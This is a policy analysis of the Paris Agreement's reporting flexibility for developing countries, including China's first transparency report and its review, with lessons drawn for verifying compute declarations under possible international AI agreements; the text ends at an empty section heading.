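# Reporting relief for developing countries under the Paris Agreement and its use in AI verification

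## The Paris reporting system and the question it raises for AI

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. Each member country sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gases, reports to the others on its emissions and progress, and submits the report for review. Article 13 governs this reporting. It covers all countries, but a developing country that lacks the capacity to meet some of the rules may follow a looser version of them. The treaty calls this *flexibility*. China, the world's largest emitter, used flexibility in its first report, filed in December 2024.

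A similar concession could appear in an international agreement on AI, under which states would report on computing power instead of emissions. *Reporting relief* here means any loosening of a state's duty to report or undergo review, under any agreement.

### Why climate agreements rest on national reports

A country calculates its total emissions rather than measuring them directly. It multiplies the amount of each activity, such as tonnes of coal burned or cement produced, by an estimate of the gas that one unit releases, and adds up the results in a *greenhouse gas inventory*. The country's own ministries, statistical offices and companies hold most of the underlying figures. Other governments can check the arithmetic and compare the inventory with outside data, but they start from the figures the country reports.

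The Paris Agreement relies more on these reports than the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did. Kyoto set binding emission limits for developed countries and had a compliance body with an enforcement branch. Under Paris, a country must have a target and take measures aimed at it, but has no legal duty to reach the target. Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) recounts that the European Union and small island states wanted such a duty and that the United States, China and India were among those who refused. That left publicity as the main pressure on a country that falls behind. Bodansky's *Paris Agreement* (2021) lists reliance on transparency, in place of legal bindingness, among the treaty's defining features.

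### The split of 1992 and the quarrel at Copenhagen

The first climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, listed roughly the developed countries in its Annex I. The rest, including China and India, came to count as developing. Article 12, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, requires every party to report an inventory of its emissions and a general description of the steps it is taking. Annex I countries must also describe their policies in detail and give a specific estimate of how those policies will affect emissions. They had six months to file a first report. Other countries had three years, counted either from when they joined or from when funding for the work became available, and the least developed countries could file when they chose.

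The 1992 text already treats limited capacity as a ground for relief, since it requires each party to provide its inventory only "to the extent its capacities permit". But a country's duties depended mostly on which list it was on, and the lists reflected countries' circumstances in 1992.

This arrangement was under strain by December 2009, when governments met in Copenhagen to settle what would follow Kyoto's first round of targets. The United States and Europe wanted fast-growing developing countries to promise lower emissions relative to the size of their economies and to accept international monitoring. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described a dispute that set wealthy Western nations against China and India. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called international verification possibly the biggest sticking point in the talks. It quoted the Indian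 negotiator Jairam Ramesh: "Are you worried China and India will make up our figures?" The commentator answered that Washington worried little about India, which had a free press, but a good deal about China, whose official statistics had a reputation for manipulation.

American negotiators drew an analogy to the Cold War, according to a Brookings analysis, arguing that when a problem needs everyone's restraint, each side must be able to check the others. China and India answered that foreign monitoring infringed their sovereignty and insulted their own regulators. On 17 December, the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, made transparency a condition of any American signature. The same day, according to Dialogue Earth, the Chinese vice foreign minister He Yafei said China could consider exchanges of information, dialogue and cooperation if they did not interfere with its sovereignty. A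 day later, Obama (2009) told delegates in *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference* that an agreement without accountability would be "empty words on a page". He said accountability measures need not be intrusive, and he made American help in raising $100 billion of climate finance conditional on an accord that included them.

Under the compromise, China accepted that developing countries would report every two years on their emissions and their efforts to limit them. In return, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, outsiders would examine the reports through "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that protected national sovereignty. Governments added detail to the scheme at Cancun the following year. Developed countries kept a separate procedure, with yearly inventories and a process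 with a less gentle name, "international assessment and review".

### One system, with flexibility

In 2011 governments opened talks on a new agreement that would be "applicable to all Parties", and the mandate for those talks, as Bodansky points out, did not mention the annexes. The United States would not accept two reporting systems after 2020. Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer until early 2017, gives the American view in *The Who, What, and When of "Flexibility" in the Paris Agreement's Transparency* (2018). She traces the solution to a joint statement that the United States and China issued a few months before the Paris conference. Both governments supported an enhanced transparency system that would give flexibility "to those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities".

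Biniaz concludes from that wording that there would be one system, with flexibility for countries with limited capacity rather than for developing countries as a class. The Chinese position looks less settled in Rajamani's account. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating coalition that included China, argued for separate requirements until the end of the Paris conference, and gave way only to the European Union and the Umbrella Group, a coalition of other developed countries. Both accounts can be right, because a government can agree to a sentence about flexibility and then work with its allies to make that flexibility so broad that it amounts to a second system.

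Article 13 repeated the joint statement's wording almost exactly, which left open who decides whether a country "needs" flexibility. Governments settled this in the detailed reporting and review rules they adopted at Katowice, Poland, in 2018 (decision 18/CMA.1, or *the 2018 rules*). Flexibility is *self-determined*, meaning that the developing country decides whether it needs it, within the limits the rules set for each provision, and reviewers may not question the decision.

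### How a report moves through the system

The Paris cycle has three steps, and a World Resources Institute guide explains them under the 2018 rules. The first is the *biennial transparency report*, which countries file every two years, starting with reports due by the end of 2024. Every country must include its emissions inventory and the information others need to track progress toward its target. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they provide to developing ones. Other parts are recommended but not required, such as the account of climate impacts and adaptation, and developing countries' account of the support they need and receive. Small island states and the least developed countries may report at their discretion. Even under the standard rule, a report filed in 2024 has to cover emissions only up to 2022.

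The *technical expert review* begins as soon as the country has filed. The UN climate secretariat picks a team from a roster of experts, most of them nominated by governments, and appoints two lead reviewers, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The standard rule for a first report is an in-country review, in which the team travels to the country. In a centralized review the experts meet in one place, probably Bonn, and in a desk review they work from home. The team should send its preliminary questions at least four weeks before the review week. It may ask for more information until the end of that week, and the country should make every reasonable effort to reply within two weeks. The country then has up to a month to comment on a draft before the team completes its report.

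Reviewers check whether the information is consistent with the rules, consider how the country is implementing its target, and point out where its reporting could improve. They may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough or whether domestic policies are adequate. They also may not ask whether a country that claimed flexibility could have managed without it. Reviewers may not publish information that the country marks as confidential.

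In the last step, called *facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress*, other governments can question the country. An online portal opens for written questions three months before the country's session, and the country should do its best to answer them at least a month before the session. It then gives a presentation at one of the regular UN climate meetings and takes part in a discussion, and the secretariat publishes a record. The process does not end in a penalty. The treaty has a compliance committee, but Bodansky describes its work as facilitative and non-adversarial.

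### Compute, declarations and verification

Proposals for international agreements on AI usually start from hardware. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Most of it comes from *AI chips*, processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A *training run* is the continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Its size is a count of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and one such operation is a *FLOP*. The total follows from a simple product:

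total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of the chips' full speed actually achieved

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, could perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This run would exceed an agreement's limit of 10^25 FLOP, and someone who knew only the chips and the dates could tell that it might.

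This is why people who want limits that a rival can check focus on compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They explain that drafters who use a *compute threshold* set an amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors must then account for every collection of chips that exceeds it.

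Most existing chips would enter such a scheme through a *declaration*, a state's formal statement of the chips, data centres or training runs that the agreement covers. Outsiders can learn some of this without one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. A truthful declaration would also give the chips' locations and what they are computing, which ownership data alone does not show.

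*Verification* means checking whether the declaration is truthful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of compute took place as described and complied with the rules. They must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has hidden others. For example, a state might declare one data centre and one training run between March and June. Its description of that run could be accurate in every detail while a second, undeclared data centre trains a model well over the limit.

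An emissions inventory is a declaration in much the same sense, and in both fields other states depend on someone who knows more than they do, but the checks differ. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even when a state is determined to conceal a violation. Paris reviewers work mainly from the country's own report and its answers to their questions, and they have to accept a developing country's claim that it lacks capacity. That may be tolerable when the purpose is to help countries report better over time, but it is much harder to accept between rivals who would each be giving up an advantage in reliance on the other's word.

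No agreement yet obliges states to report compute to one another. The latest understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, from November 2026, is about human control over military AI, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Interest in firmer commitments is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers an appeal by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the two countries might check each other's safety commitments, and concludes that practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

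If such an agreement required states to declare their compute, its drafters would soon face the same problem as climate negotiators. Many states have few chips and few officials who could count them, so some relief for those states would be reasonable. But a *frontier AI power*, a state whose companies train models at or near the leading edge, might ask for relief too. In practice, the two such powers are the United States and China, and China already has developing-country status under the climate treaties and uses the relief that comes with it. Could China, or any later frontier power, claim similar relief when declaring its chips and training runs, and what would verifiers then be unable to see?

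## How to read the Paris flexibility rules

The second paragraph of Article 13 grants flexibility but does not specify which rules a country may relax. Paragraph 89 of Decision 1/CP.21, which governments adopted together with the treaty in 2015, added that flexibility could extend to the scope, frequency and level of detail of reports, and to the scope of the review. The 2018 rules replaced this general permission with a fixed list of concessions, each in its own numbered paragraph. A government that wants relief has to find it on that list and cannot rely on Article 13 alone.

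Biniaz says the negotiators had to answer three linked questions: who would be eligible for relief, what they could relax, and when. Generous answers to all three would in practice have split the common system into two again, while strict answers would have left countries with real difficulties unable to comply. In the end, the negotiators were generous about who may claim relief and fairly strict about what it covers.

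### What a country may relax

The official text, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), contains sixteen concessions. Twelve relax the requirements for the report's content, and four relax the review or the questioning by other governments. The table compares each with the standard rule, much as an expert group did for developing countries in UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026). A *category* is one type of source, such as cement production or cattle. Amounts are in kilotonnes (kt), or thousands of tonnes, of CO2 equivalent, which expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

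| Subject (paragraph) | Standard rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Key categories (25) | The largest categories, up to 95 percent of emissions | Up to at least 85 percent |
| Uncertainty (29) | Numerical estimate and discussion for all categories | Discussion in words for key categories, where data for a numerical estimate are unavailable |
| Small categories a country may leave out (32) | Each below 0.05 percent of the national total or 500 kt, whichever is lower; together below 0.1 percent | Each below 0.1 percent or 1,000 kt, whichever is lower; together below 0.2 percent |
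| Quality plan (34) | Mandatory | Encouraged |
| Quality checks (35) | Mandatory | Encouraged |
| Gases (48) | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any of the other four that the country's target or its carbon trading covers, or that it has reported before |
| First year of data (57) | 1990, then every year | The reference year or period of the country's target, then every year from at least 2020 |
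| Latest year of data (58) | No more than two years before filing | Three years before filing |
| Effects of climate policies (85) | Estimates of emission cuts, to the extent possible | Encouraged |
| Projections of emissions (92) | Mandatory | Encouraged |
| Length of projections (95) | 15 years past the next year ending in zero or five | To the end of the country's target |
| Detail of projections (102) | Full method and coverage | Less detailed method or coverage |
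| Form of review (159) | In-country for the first report and at least two reports in ten years | Centralized |
| Replies to reviewers (162(c)) | Every reasonable effort within two weeks | Encouraged within three weeks |
| Comments on the draft review (162(f)) | Within one month | Within three months |
| Written answers to other governments (192(c)) | One month before the session | Two weeks before the session |

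To find its key categories, a country ranks its sources by size and works down the list until it has covered 95 percent of the total. It should then make every effort to use the recommended method for each of them, which often needs detailed national data. With relief, it can stop at 85 percent. In a country that emits 100 million tonnes, sources worth about 10 million tonnes then drop out of the key group. They still count toward the total, but the country can estimate them more crudely. If it also uses the relief on uncertainty, it has to discuss uncertainty only for its key categories and can leave out every source beyond the 85 percent.

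The omission rule takes a little arithmetic. The relaxed limit for a single category is

limit = the lower of (0.1 percent × national total) and 1,000 kt

The percentage and the fixed amount give the same limit when a country emits one billion tonnes a year. Below that level, the percentage applies. A country that emits 50 million tonnes may leave out a category of up to 50,000 tonnes, compared with 25,000 under the standard rule. Above one billion tonnes, the fixed amount applies. For a country that emits 10 billion tonnes, 0.1 percent would be 10 million tonnes, but the rule allows only 1 million for any one category. The limit on all omissions together has no fixed amount, so it rises with the country's emissions. At 0.2 percent, the same country could leave out almost 20 million tonnes in total, which is more than many small countries emit.

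The concessions on years can leave long gaps. A country that measures its target against 2005 must report that year and every year from 2020, but may leave out 1990 to 2004 and 2006 to 2019. If it files in 2024, its latest figures may be for 2021 instead of 2022. The standard rule requires a country whose inventory ends in 2022 to project its emissions to 2040, but relief lets a country stop at 2030 if its target ends then.

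Not all of the sixteen concessions set a minimum that a country claiming relief must still meet. Biniaz calls these minimums "floors" and counts them among the safeguards in the rules, because the country cannot simply do nothing: "instead of doing X, it must do Y". For example, a country may report as few as three gases, but it cannot drop one that it has already reported or that its own target covers. In five of the concessions, however, the relaxed rule is only an encouragement. For the quality plan, the quality checks, the effects of policies and the projections, a country that claims relief may supply nothing at all.

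The change of verb also affects the review. Under the UNFCCC rules, review teams issue a "recommendation" when a country has fallen short of something it *shall* do, and a milder "encouragement" for anything weaker. By that logic, a country that claims relief on projections can expect at most an encouragement to provide them. Projections are also less common than emissions data in practice. *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), the UNFCCC secretariat's synthesis of the first reports, draws on reports from 105 Parties, as the treaty calls its member countries, for its chapter on emissions and from 53 for its chapter on projections.

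The relief from in-country review applies even when a review team recommends that a country's next report be reviewed in the country, so a developing country can choose another centralized review. A review team needs a country's consent to visit even if that country has no flexibility.

Some gaps in a report are unrelated to flexibility. Any country may use the simplest estimation method for a key category if it lacks the resources for a better one and documents why. Any country may also combine figures to protect confidential business or military information. The reporting tables have separate codes for emissions that do not occur and for those the country did not estimate, counted elsewhere or treats as confidential. Flexibility has its own code, FX, with a box for the explanation, so a reader can usually tell whether a country attributes a gap to limited capacity or to something else.

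### Relief does not cover how often a country reports

Under the Paris rules, developing countries must report at least every two years unless they are least developed countries or small island developing states. Summaries of the system often wrongly include frequency among the things that developing countries may relax. Paragraph 89 of decision 1/CP.21 does mention frequency, and the 2018 rules repeat the phrase, but the next paragraph of the decision (numbered 91 in some copies) limits it. Slides from PATPA, the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, quote that paragraph as requiring all Parties outside those two groups to report "no less frequently than on a biennial basis".

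None of the sixteen concessions lets any other country skip a report or file only every four years. The closest one allows the data to be a year older, but doesn't change how often a country must report. China belongs to neither exempt group, so it must report every two years, like the European Union or Japan, and its second report is due on 31 December 2026. The 2018 rules also include a guiding principle that countries should maintain at least the frequency and quality of reporting they already owed under the 1992 convention.

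### Who may claim it

Biniaz sets out three ways to decide which countries qualify for flexibility. Governments could have restricted it to existing categories, such as the least developed countries and small island states. They could have written criteria and tested each country against them. Or they could have let each developing country decide for itself.

Categories would have left out the many developing countries outside those two groups that have trouble with some part of the reporting. They can also include countries that need no help. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is on the UN's list of small island developing states, so it may report at its discretion, though it did file a first report. The label "developing" is also very broad. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) counts only six of the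 Commonwealth's 56 members as developed, and the other fifty range from Tuvalu to India.

According to Biniaz, it was hard to set criteria for which developing countries qualify for flexibility because the capacity a country needs differs from one requirement to the next, so a single test would not work, and because developing countries had long resisted any legal subdivision of their group beyond the two that already existed. This political objection was probably what ruled criteria out, since the technical problem looks more manageable. There are only sixteen concessions, and the one on gases already includes a factual test of whether the country has reported the gas before.

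That left self-selection, and Biniaz lists the conditions that made it acceptable. A country must claim each concession separately, explain its capacity constraint, and estimate when it will improve. The concessions are limited to particular provisions and have floors. The 2018 rules adopted all of these conditions, though the floors are missing in the places described above. The rules also kept part of the category approach, since the least developed countries and small island states have discretion without having to claim it, but they contain no criteria for need.

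### Making a claim

Under paragraph 6 of the UNFCCC rules, a country claiming flexibility "shall clearly indicate" the provision to which it applies, "concisely clarify" the country's capacity constraints and give its own estimate of when it will improve. Paragraph 149(e) extends the ban on questioning a claim to these time frames.

Azerbaijan's claims, reproduced in the UNFCCC compilation, are an example. Its inventory covers only 1990 and 2020 to 2022. The reasons it gives include shortages of time and expertise, and a language barrier for the people who supply data, mainly in agriculture. It plans to translate the relevant parts of the international guidelines into Azerbaijani. It discusses uncertainty only in words, partly because the uncertainty calculator in the official inventory software has bugs. It omits projections, saying it lacks the expertise and data to make them.

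These explanations are frank, and some would be useful to anyone who wanted to help. The time frames are weaker. Azerbaijan intends to provide projections in its third report, which is a definite commitment, but it promises improvement on uncertainty only in the next cycles, "when analytical tools are available". It gives two dates for quality checks, the third reporting cycle and 2025, although third reports are not due until 2028. It also invokes the concession on the age of data, even though figures up to 2022 would satisfy the standard rule for a report filed in 2024. A review team might notice these problems, but paragraph 149(e) bars it from reviewing the time frames.

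Reviewers can still examine the rest of the report, and they help the country identify what training or support it needs. It is less clear whether they may object when a country gives no time frame at all. Countries must give one, and omitting it is different from giving an implausible one, but a cautious team could read the ban as covering both.

The secretariat's guidance is fairly cautious. UNFCCC's *How to operationalize paragraph 147 of the Modalities, Procedures, and Guidelines*, a paper for the first meeting of lead reviewers, draws on the analysis of 171 earlier reports by developing countries between 2015 and 2023. It suggests that where a country has no working system for collecting data, experts should help it build one instead of discussing advanced methods, which seems sensible. It also suggests that a team may avoid raising an issue if the country's report explains why it departed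 from a rule, or if the country has reported needing support that would fix the problem. This second suggestion is not limited to the sixteen concessions. If teams follow it widely, developing countries could get much the same leniency on provisions for which the 2018 rules offer no relief, and the fixed list would matter less than Biniaz expected.

### For how long, and how many countries used it

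The rules set no end date for flexibility. Biniaz explains that no one could name a date by which a country's capacity would necessarily be sufficient, so governments settled for requiring each country to give its own estimate. A country can claim the same flexibility in report after report, and it faces no consequence under the rules if it misses its estimate.

The UNFCCC synthesis gives the first figures on how this worked. It covers reports filed by 15 April 2025, including those of 66 developing countries. Forty-seven of these countries (about 71 percent) used at least one of the twelve concessions on content. The count leaves out the concessions on review and questioning, so the other 19 could include a country that filed a full report but chose a centralized review.

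Countries gave no time frame for improvement in nearly half of the instances, although paragraph 6 requires one. When they did give one, they most often named their second report or the year 2025, which was the usual target for uncertainty estimates and for a longer run of past data. Many countries that had left out some of the seven gases planned to add them by 2028. A few time frames extended to the sixth report, which would be due in 2034. The second reports, due at the end of December 2026, will be the first chance to see whether countries give up concessions when they said they would.

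Countries seem to have used the relief on greenhouse gas inventories most. PATPA's *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026) covers a February 2026 workshop in Bangkok for people who prepare biennial transparency reports. Most participating countries had used relief on the inventory, several had used it on projections, and two said they had used it on the effects of policies. The group was self-selected, so this gives only a rough idea of the pattern.

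The 71 percent figure covers only developing countries that had filed by April 2025. The countries with the least capacity are probably overrepresented among those that had not filed, and nobody knows how much relief they would have claimed. The figure also gives a country that used one minor concession the same weight as a country that used ten.

### Should reviewers be able to question a claim?

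The practical argument for self-selection is that governments would not have agreed to much else. Article 13 calls for a review that is "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of sovereignty. To judge whether a country lacked capacity, outsiders would have had to examine its ministries' staffing, budgets and data systems, and then tell its government that it could have done better. At Copenhagen, China and India had already objected to outside scrutiny.

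People who prepare the reports make a related argument about participation. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), published by GIZ, the German government's development agency, records discussions among about 80 people from 37 countries and various organisations. It highlights the remark "Flexibility enables participation" and reports that relief let developing countries prepare a complete report despite limited capacity. Many of these people benefit from the relief, so their approval is not surprising. But they also know what it takes to reconstruct fuel statistics from 1990, and their point is plausible, because a country that had to meet every standard rule or fail might not file.

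Another argument for not letting reviewers reject a claim is that it encourages candour. If they could reject one, a government would have a reason to hide its weak spots, perhaps by filling a gap with a number it did not believe. An honest FX in the table is better than a number like that. The first reports are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. According to the UNFCCC synthesis, 40 of the 66 developing countries set out clear needs for training or support, and 25 outlined plans for improvement. Some of them might have been just as open under a stricter rule, since admitting a need is also a way to ask for money.

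One large objection to these rules is that nothing in the procedure tests whether a country needs flexibility. A country that would prefer not to publish its emissions of fluorinated gases can make the same entry, with the same explanation, as a country that cannot estimate them. This hardly matters for a small emitter, because little information is lost, but the procedure treats a large emitter with a strong statistical office the same way, and there it matters much more.

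Other governments can make up for some of this. The rules bar review teams from questioning a claim but contain no matching ban for governments in the later question session. However, that session covers how a country is carrying out its target and support for developing countries, and a country may answer that a question falls outside this scope. The sessions can also come late. According to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), 108 Parties were expected to still need first-round questioning after the November 2026 session, a month before the second reports fall due.

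On balance, self-selection achieved its political purpose. The worst outcome, in which every developing country claims relief as a matter of course, has not happened, since 19 of the 66 took none on the content of their reports. The conditions attached to self-selection have worked less well. In return for not having to prove their need, countries were supposed to explain their use of relief and say when they would improve, but in close to half the cases they did not say when.

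### If a country does not report at all

A country can claim all sixteen concessions and still comply with the agreement, but filing no report is a breach unless the country is a least developed country or a small island state. Only 88 of the 195 Parties had filed by the deadline of 31 December 2024. About 132 had filed by March 2026, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat.

Overdue reports go to the compliance committee. In 2025 it opened 208 cases for overdue climate plans and overdue reports. A country that owed both could account for two cases. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American policy organisation, mistakenly reported in August 2026 that 208 Parties had failed in their duties, although the agreement had only 195 Parties.

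The committee wrote to the countries concerned, gave them extra time to respond, sent reminders and offered consultations. Thirteen overdue mandatory reports arrived between October 2025 and the committee's March 2026 meeting, according to the UNFCCC's account. By July, 105 Parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not. Most of the remaining 75 or so are presumably least developed countries and small island states, which cannot be late. Fourteen is few for a process without penalties, although the extra eighteen months may have mattered more than the letters.

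A country that does not file a report still faces questioning by other governments. If it has filed nothing twelve months after the deadline, the secretariat arranges for it to appear before them at the next opportunity, although they would have no report or expert review to question it about.

The stronger pressure to report may be financial. The Commonwealth Secretariat notes that climate funds want evidence of working national data systems before they approve large investments, so a country that does not report risks losing money. This gives poorer countries a reason to report but has little effect on countries that do not need the funds. Funding problems also contribute to the reporting delays. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for much of this reporting, provided about $14.9 million to Commonwealth countries for their first reports, but payments often came late.

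A country can end its reporting duty altogether only by leaving the Paris Agreement, as the United States did. It filed a first report, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and ceased to be a Party a year later. The committee's July 2026 figures for climate plans reflect this, adding up to 194 Parties. The United States therefore does not have to file a second report under the Agreement, and the committee has no case to open against it. Its separate reporting duties under the 1992 convention last as long as it remains in that treaty.

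### The review due by 2028

Governments must review the 2018 rules by 2028, drawing on experience with the reports, the expert reviews and the questioning, and update them if they see fit. They have not set a date to start the review. In a discussion paper of March 2026, C2ES treats the UN climate conference at the end of 2028 as the effective deadline and urges governments to begin well before it. C2ES wants governments to clarify ambiguous wording and align the rules with later decisions on subjects such as carbon markets and finance, without reopening old political disputes. It does not list who may claim flexibility among the likely topics.

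The practitioners in the GIZ report mostly wanted lighter inventory requirements. They suggested more flexibility for countries that lack the data for the required methods, and a simpler paragraph on uncertainty. Several proposals would replace 1990 as the first year of data with a fixed year, such as 2000 or 2005, or a moving date twenty years back. One suggestion would instead add a requirement for developing countries to report the support they receive. These were individual proposals, and participants disagreed about them.

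Governments normally make these decisions by consensus. If they cannot agree on changes, the present rules stay in use, including the one that lets each developing country judge its own need for flexibility. A government that likes that rule can therefore keep it by withholding agreement.

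## How China claimed flexibility and how the claim was reviewed

China filed its first biennial transparency report (BTR) at the end of December 2024, along with an older type of climate report, as Xinhua reported in *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025). According to *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a set of slides by Gao, Ma and colleagues at institutes under China's environment ministry, preparing the BTR involved 32 ministries and departments, over 300 experts who drafted or checked the text, and more than 100 meetings.

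China reported emissions of about 14.3 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent for 2021, or 13.0 billion after subtracting the carbon that forests and other land absorbed. The energy sector produced 77 percent of the 14.3 billion tonnes. The inventory covers only 2005, 2020 and 2021. China's 2030 target uses 2005 as its reference year.

### What China claimed

A table in the inventory part of the report goes through the eight concessions that apply to inventories. This is a condensed version:

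| Concession | What China did | Reason given | Promised improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key categories | Did not use it | None needed | None needed |
| Uncertainty | Gave no numerical uncertainty for trends | No underlying data | Better data, then estimates "as appropriate" |
| Small categories | Left out some uses of fluorinated gases and some wetland sources | No statistics or literature | Surveys, then a decision on whether to report |
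| Quality plan | Had no plan | "Not involved" | Write a plan |
| Quality checks | Made checks, but without a plan | "Not involved" | Make checks under the plan |
| Gases | Reported six of seven, without nitrogen trifluoride | No basic statistics | Better data, then a decision on whether to report |
| First year of data | Reported 2005, then 2020 onwards | Too few statistics for the years since 1990 | Better data, then a decision on whether to report |
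| Latest year of data | Stopped at 2021 | Statistics arrive too late | Same as for the first year |

China gives no date for any of the improvements it lists, and in four rows it commits only to deciding later whether to report. These entries don't seem to meet the 2018 rules' requirement for time frames.

China used only some of the flexibility available to it. It could have ended its list of key categories at 85 percent of emissions, but it kept to the stricter threshold. It also used only part of the relief on uncertainty. It gave numerical ranges for individual sources, such as plus or minus 36.4 percent for waste incineration, and left out only the uncertainty of changes over time.

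The entry on small categories is less clear-cut. For a country of China's size, the relief raises the limit for leaving out any one category from 500 to 1,000 kt. China cites an expert estimate that the missing uses of fluorinated gases come to less than 1,000 kt. If they also come to less than 500 kt, China may not have needed the relief for them. The same entry mentions flooded land, which China left out because it had no method for estimating the emissions, rather than because they were small. Flooded land includes hydropower reservoirs, which can release methane, and China has some of the largest hydropower resources in the world.

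The two entries on quality are odder. China put "not involved", presumably a translation of "not applicable", where it should have named a capacity constraint. Gao and colleagues describe a three-level audit system and a stable technical team. A government with both could surely have written a plan for checking its inventory, and China now promises to do so.

China also used relief not listed in this table. It gave no emissions projections and chose a centralized review. In total, it used at least eight of the sixteen concessions.

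### The missing gas

The electronics industry is the main user of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). Makers of chips and flat-panel displays use it to clean the chambers where they deposit thin films. On the scale China's inventory uses, a tonne of NF3 causes about as much warming over a century as 16,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Leaving it out probably makes little difference to the national total. A thousand tonnes of NF3 would count as 16.1 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or about 0.1 percent of China's emissions in 2021. But China could not have left out that much under the rule on small categories, because the relaxed limit corresponds to very little gas:

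1,000,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent ÷ 16,100 = about 62 tonnes of NF3

The concession on gases has no such limit. China would lose it for NF3, and have to start reporting the gas, if its carbon market or a later target covered NF3. The market covers only carbon dioxide and two fluorinated gases other than NF3.

China's stated reason was that it had no basic statistics. In April 2026 Canada asked how China identifies producers of fluorinated gases and tracks what they make. China answered that it surveys these producers every year on how much they produce, use, import and export. The answer does not list the gases, so the survey may not include NF3, but it suggests that China would not have to start from nothing. *Advancing Non-CO2 Greenhouse Gas Mitigation in China* (2025), by the Beijing institute iGDP, lists NF3 among the fluorinated gases.

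Production figures are still not enough to estimate emissions, because most NF3 breaks down while it cleans the chamber, and equipment at the factory can destroy much of the rest. The inventory team would need to know how much gas each plant uses and how well its equipment works. Electronics companies may have that information without having reported it to the government.

The missing NF3 figure would have been a very rough sign of activity in China's chip and display factories, because a national total combines the two industries and falls when factories install better equipment. Nothing in the public record suggests that China left the gas out to protect its chip industry, but the procedure could not have detected such a motive. No government asked about NF3 in the written questions of 2026.

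### The review in Bonn

UNFCCC (2026) lists 82 reviews of first reports up to May 2026. Seventeen of them were centralized, including those of China, Brazil, Indonesia and Argentina. Review teams visited Mexico, South Africa and Malaysia, as well as Bhutan and the Maldives, whose governments are far smaller than China's. In the week of 15 to 19 September 2025, one team examined China's report in Bonn while another examined Thailand's in Bangkok.

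China's seven reviewers came from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Türkiye, with the Russian and Brazilian reviewers leading the team. Five reviewed the inventory, and the other two covered climate policies and progress toward the target. The team began sending written questions on 20 August, and Gao and colleagues count more than 80.

Some of these questions were about why information was missing. The Chinese team went back through its records and usually explained that a provision did not apply to China or that China's methods or data were not ready. Other questions were about methods, data sources, or the codes that mark gaps in the reporting tables. Gao and colleagues conclude that the next report should explain such gaps "instead of simply 'skipping' them".

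This suggests that reviewers can learn a good deal without challenging a claim to relief. They may ask where a number is, and a country that wants a smooth review has reason to answer. A visit would have made it easier to follow up with the officials who produce the statistics. But the questions and answers are not public, so other governments will learn only what the review report includes.

That report seems to be late. The slides by Gao and colleagues describe it as "Currently Under preparation". They appear to come from a meeting in Brunei on 3–6 August 2026, almost eleven months after the review week, according to the dates in the National Institute for Environmental Studies' *Summary of the 23rd Workshop on Greenhouse Gas Inventories in Asia (WGIA23)*. The report does not appear to have been published since. UNFCCC has already published the *Report on the technical expert review of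 the first biennial transparency report* for Germany, which was reviewed a week before China, and the report on Cuba, which was reviewed in May 2026.

The delay is also longer than in an earlier round. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) came out less than thirteen months after China filed that report. This time at least nineteen months passed, assuming the slides were up to date. Nobody has publicly explained the delay, but part of the reason is that the review began almost eight months after filing. China may also have taken the full three months it is allowed to comment on the draft, as it did in 2017, when according to UNFCCC it received a draft on 11 August and replied on 10 November.

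According to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), the publication of a review report starts the stage in which other governments ask questions. China went through that stage in spring 2026, apparently without a published report. None of the questions it received refers to a finding by the reviewers, which is consistent with there being no report. If so, governments had to question China without the one independent assessment that the Paris system provides.

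### What other governments asked

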